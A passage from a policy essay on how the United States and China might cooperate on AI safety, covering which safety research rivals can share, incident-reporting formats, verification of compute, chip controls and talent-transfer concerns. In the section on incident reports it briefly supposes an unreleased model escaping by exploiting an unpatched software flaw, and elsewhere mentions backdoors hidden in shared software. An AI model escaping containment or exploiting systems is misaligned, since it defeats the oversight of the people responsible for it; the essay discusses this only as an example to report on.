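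The leader can also win over the follower by sharing technology with it. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear agency, models a pact in which the follower gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the deal because it would lose more by breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between leader and follower. In AI, Washington might offer China medical models or help running power grids in exchange for limits on self-improving systems. China would have to value the offer more than the chance to catch up, which will be harder to achieve while Washington is also tightening the supply of chips.

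## Which safety knowledge can rivals share, and what are the risks?

A lab that explains a safety method to a rival may prevent an accident that would have hurt them both. It may also help the rival build a stronger model. The fullest attempt to work out which safety research carries that danger comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

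Countries have shared safety technology with enemies before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. AI safety methods are often harder to share, because many of them change the model itself in ways that can also make it better at other things.

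### How risky is each kind of safety research?

Bucknall and colleagues look for four dangers. Shared research could make AI more capable everywhere, including at harmful tasks. It could help one rival more than the other, or reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a power grid. Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

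| Research area | More capable AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a company used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations, such as testing whether a model can help make a weapon | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
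| Infrastructure, such as shared computers for safety research | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that protocols and verification are the easier places to cooperate, but they don't advise against the other two. Their ratings are judgements and cover only the risks, so someone deciding whether to share a test would also need to know how many accidents it might prevent. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, so a Chinese team might have rated some risks differently, especially the risk of letting foreigners inspect a data centre.

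The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) cites this study when it calls research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. It adds that sharing much of this research puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both documents, so the citation is not an independent endorsement.

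### What could a lab hand over?

Incident reports are the easiest safety knowledge to share, provided the two sides separate the format from the contents. They can agree on the format while revealing almost nothing, because it is a protocol that specifies which events count, how serious they must be and who should be told.

A completed report can reveal sensitive information. If a lab reports that an unreleased model escaped by finding a new flaw in a common program, a rival learns how capable the model is, and perhaps how to exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed. Guest and Williams warn that a rival who knows exactly what a country's AI can do may take bolder hostile actions. A first report could therefore give the time, the type of damage and the addresses of the attacking machines, and leave out the model's abilities. Leaving out the flaw is harder to justify, because the victim may need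 to know about it to stop the attack.

Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues report that people at the 2026 WAIC suggested the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to him as a precedent. In that agreement, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules and signals for ships and aircraft that met at close quarters. Neither navy had to trust the other or adopt its laws. An AI version could be a shared list of incident types, a reporting form and thresholds for deciding which reports are urgent.

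Rivals can also develop methods for verifying commitments together fairly safely, because these methods check claims the developer has already made. If a company says it trained a model with a certain amount of computing power, the inspector needs to confirm only that number. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

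The danger grows when inspectors start using a verification method. Someone who visits a data centre to count chips also sees its security systems. A partner who helped design the counting device might have hidden a flaw in it to make cheating possible later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

Sharing dangerous-capability tests requires more care. To find the limits of what a model can do, testers look for ways to get better answers from it, and these techniques can also improve the model in ordinary use. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, raised their scores on many tasks. A good test of whether a model can design a pathogen also lets anyone trying to build such a model measure their progress, and the questions may contain dangerous knowledge.

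Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, distinguishes between how to organise a test and what goes into it. The two countries could discuss how to set up a red team, but should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or specialist biological knowledge. Singer, who also worked on the Bucknall study, wants AI companies to help the US government decide what is safe to say, while officials keep the companies' own interests in mind.

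American nuclear laboratories already separate methods from secrets in this way. According to the Asia Society, they have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. They also worked with Anthropic on software that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing with China would be more sensitive, but Chinese evaluators can already do some of this work. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab ran its own tests for extreme risks and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. Sharing general methods would therefore reveal less than it would have a few years ago.

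The hardest case is a technique that makes models both safer and more useful, which none of the four research areas quite covers. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model better at refusing dangerous requests, but also better at following instructions, including a military's. Guest and Williams point out that even research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

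Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests that Americans would probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". The principle is sensible, but nobody has a scale for measuring safety in percentages, and a 2 per cent capability gain could matter if it were in hacking. A lab could roughly estimate a technique's effects by training the same model with and without it, then comparing the two on safety and capability tests. It should also check whether the technique is already public. The basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, has been public since 2017, so refusing to discuss it would not keep it from rivals.

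### Do meetings help China acquire technology?

Some American critics worry less about the agenda than about who attends. The best data on this comes from *Overseas Professionals and Technology Transfer to China* (Fedasiuk and Weinstein, 2020), which covers 208 associations of Chinese professionals abroad. Of these, 126 (61 per cent) advertised exchanging technical information with China, bringing scientists there or contributing to its talent programmes. Fewer than a third of the 126 were in the United States.

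Of 53 such associations with websites in both Chinese and English, 20 left important text out of the English version, and 19 of those 20 advertised technology transfer in Chinese. Chinese party and government bodies praised 43 per cent of the groups that advertised transfer, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

However, the 61 per cent figure is probably too high. Fedasiuk and Weinstein searched the associations' websites for certain phrases. Some, such as "technology transfer", are specific, but "exchange and cooperation" and "overseas Chinese" could appear on almost any such group's website. The sample also came largely from federations and programmes that link overseas professionals with China, so it does not represent Chinese associations in general. Fedasiuk and Weinstein add that members may not know what their association advertises, and that they themselves often could not tell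 whether a group was working for the state or simply sharing knowledge as scientists do.

These arrangements can be quite open. In December 2000, the Silicon Valley Chinese Overseas Business Association agreed to recommend talented people in science, technology and business to the government of Sichuan province, which promised to help them find partners and start companies. The association published the agreement on its website. Such recruiting is usually legal, although it can serve Chinese industrial policy.

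Some people have been convicted of outright theft. Yang Chunlai, a former president of an association of Chinese-American scientists and engineers, pleaded guilty in 2012 to stealing source code from a Chicago derivatives exchange company. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank critical of Beijing, says that overseas groups with ties to the Chinese Communist Party's influence network have directly supported illicit technology transfer.

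Yang and Ding didn't need a safety workshop to take files, because they already had access to the companies' systems. A careful organiser can restrict workshop talks to public or approved material. Spies may still target participants, so a lab could reasonably send them with laptops that hold nothing valuable.

None of this justifies suspecting Chinese engineers as a group. The associations that Fedasiuk and Weinstein found advertising technology transfer had about 145,000 members, out of a Chinese diaspora of at least 60 million. Most members have probably never passed on a secret, and many join to find work or to get support against discrimination. Limiting what any employee can copy would protect a lab better than suspecting people because of their ancestry, and would also guard against thieves who aren't Chinese.

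### What does Beijing gain by talking?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, expects that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. In this view, China can use talks to look responsible and delay measures it doesn't want while giving up almost nothing. The United States may also end up treating a government that censors its own AI models as a partner in setting rules for everyone.

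A 2015 agreement between Presidents Xi and Obama sets a bad precedent. They agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. Whether a hack broke the agreement depended on the government's motive, and neither side trusted the other to judge that.

Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong about the consequences. He would ask whether an arrangement is better than none and whether it gives Washington something new to check. The prestige Beijing gains is also easy to overestimate, since officials from around the world came to WAIC in 2026 without any American concession. Delay is the more serious risk, but Washington can limit it by continuing to write its own safety rules during the talks and, as Sheehan recommends, by walking away if Chinese officials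 only want to discuss chips.

### When "safety" means censorship

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials have often used it to refer to public order and control of information. When Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI at WAIC, he could have meant AI that people can switch off, or AI that doesn't depend on American suppliers. An agreement to make AI "safe" might therefore commit the United States and China to different things, and might make political censorship look like an accepted safety measure.

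But what China means by AI safety is changing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. At WAIC, Paul Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Chinese regulators now also address risks other than political content, with strict rules for companion chatbots and early safeguards for agents.

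Speeches are weak evidence of what regulators will enforce, so negotiators should avoid the general word "safety" where they can and name specific behaviors instead. "The model must not give a beginner working instructions for a nerve agent" means much the same in English and Chinese, and an agreement to test for it would not cover political speech. Agreements this specific would leave out many subjects that matter to each government, but the two are unlikely to agree on those anyway.

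### Can anyone check the promises?

Rivals can share some safety knowledge without promising each other anything. When the United States explained its nuclear locks, it did not have to inspect Soviet missiles, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to prevent an unauthorised launch. Sheehan applies the same thinking to AI in what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Under this approach, each country makes its own models safer to avoid a disaster, whatever the other does, and they exchange information that helps both. Binding agreements would be welcome but are not necessary.

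Sheehan argues that a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, though he doesn't expect American officials to believe Chinese assurances. An official who can explain how a test works, where it fails and what happens after a bad result has probably worked on it. This is useful evidence of competence, but a competent government can still ignore the result.

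A promise to limit training would need checks. Random inspections can be effective when the inspectors know where the chips should be. If a company had secretly moved 2 per cent of its declared chips, an inspector who checked for 150 of the declared chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. These inspections would miss chips in a data centre that the company never declared, and counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for.

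Checking a model's safety is harder still, because it would take deep inspections that Geopolitechs expects the Chinese side to refuse. For now, the difficulty of verification is a good reason not to depend on a secret pledge to pause, but not to withhold a form for reporting incidents.

### Is American safety talk a blockade?

Chinese critics suspect that Washington uses AI safety to hold China back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September 2026 summit that safety talks could become another attempt at containment, according to a column by Thorbecke that Jewish World Review republished. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers think the United States asks for guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large.

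Some American proposals fit that description. According to the news site Domino Theory, McGuire wants Washington to hold narrow safety talks while restricting chip sales further to make the American lead as large as possible. The United States could then write the rules it thinks best and push China to adopt them. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as containment. Triolo made a similar criticism of a policy paper from Anthropic, arguing that the paper would make technical talks harder by attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying.

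American restrictions have also affected organisations that work on safety. In March 2025 Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List over alleged military links, which the academy disputes. The academy had helped host the 2024 meeting where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI. The Wire China (2025) reported that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks.

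The best American reply is that Washington has restricted its own companies too. In 2026 it delayed the public release of an OpenAI model and made Anthropic block foreign users from its most advanced models, which hurt both companies. Participants in unofficial talks add that a serious accident in the United States would quickly affect China. Beijing does not seem to reject this argument, since its ambassador in Washington has called for a "race to the top" on safety, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

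American officials can be sincerely concerned about safety and also want to stay ahead. Suspicion about their motives is easiest to address with proposals that China would have reason to accept even if the United States wanted to win, such as sharing a warning about a flaw in software that both countries use. A request for China to slow down is much harder to separate from competition.

### Would more chips mean more testing?

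Some of the people at WAIC who blamed chip limits for weak safety testing told Graylin that the United States would sell China more chips if it really cared about safety. But a lab could use extra chips for anything. A lab that uses 5 per cent of its computing power for tests can run twice as many if its supply doubles, but it can also train larger models, which may need more than twice as much testing.

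Anthropic argues that more chips for China would make both countries less careful, because if Chinese models caught up, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release products sooner and governments might hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic benefits from weaker Chinese competition, so it is no more neutral than the people asking for chips.

A more direct remedy would be to give researchers computing power for safety work alone. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international research cluster that several countries would pay for and run together. It could also be used to test methods for verifying what computers are doing. But they rate shared infrastructure as the riskiest of their four areas, partly because a user could secretly use the computers for something harmful. A small cluster that ran only approved tests would reduce that danger and show whether Chinese labs wanted the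 chips for testing.

### Will Washington keep its word?

Chinese experts doubt that an American agreement would last. Congress or the next president could abandon it, and some fear that a later government would use China's disclosures as evidence that China had broken the rules. People at WAIC told Graylin they were willing to cooperate but didn't expect the United States to honour a deal. They also saw nobody who, like Henry Kissinger, had enough standing in both capitals to keep a deal in place.

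Past agreements give reason to worry about American reliability. The 2024 Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, despite the treaty's careful limits on sensors, and Russia left the following year. But China has been unreliable too, and has broken off talks because of unrelated disputes.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted much better, outliving four changes of American president before the Soviet Union collapsed, probably because both navies gained from it every time their ships met. An AI arrangement would be more likely to last if each exchange were similarly useful by itself. If China receives a warning about a flaw and fixes it, a new American president can't take that benefit away. A deal in which China slows down now and receives chips years later would require far more trust.

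### Trading chips or delistings for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to consider relaxing its chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. He argues that the controls have failed to stop China from building powerful AI. In an interview with The Wire China, he compared the pact to Cold War nuclear deals.

Singer rejects any exchange of "chips for safety". Sheehan, his colleague at Carnegie, explains that making AI safe takes years of sustained effort, and that a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also keep export controls out of the talks, which they want to limit to exchanging good technical practice. This position is compatible with looser or tighter controls, whereas McGuire wants to increase the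 pressure while the talks go on.

Sheehan's argument is persuasive for research, but less so for simple actions. A government could be paid to report incidents within a day and still report them properly. The bigger problem is that the United States cannot take back chips once they reach China, while China could quietly stop testing. Renting out computing power by the month would make the exchange more even.

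China may not want the chips that Washington is most willing to sell, since Beijing held up many of the H200s approved in 2026. To get much in return, Washington would probably have to offer newer chips, which would also help Chinese military and commercial AI more.

Graylin proposes a smaller trade, a conditional pilot in which the United States would take a few Chinese companies that do no sensitive work off its sanctions, export-control and risk lists. Removal from these lists was the request he heard most often at WAIC. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against listings they consider unjustified, while Huawei has accepted that its own is permanent. Anyone could verify the removals, and the United States could reverse them if China broke the conditions.

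Sceptics answer that delisting gives companies real access to American technology in return for goodwill. Relisting a company would not recover what it had bought or learned in the meantime. Graylin accepts that the United States also lacks the officials to manage such a deal and the domestic political support to sustain it.

Washington may already be making a similar concession without getting anything for it. In June, Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that a government committee had approved new listings that remained unpublished, and that the Entity List had not been updated since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. One source said that companies marked for listing had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. Privately withholding a listing delays protection against such companies, earns less goodwill than a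 public removal, and sets no conditions.

If the aim is only to let safety researchers talk to each other, Washington could extend its export-rule exception for technical standards work to cover incident-reporting formats and general testing methods, rather than delist the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy could then take part more easily while the restrictions on selling it chips stayed in place. Beijing would see this as a much smaller gesture than a delisting, but the change would remove a specific obstacle and require no promise from China in return.
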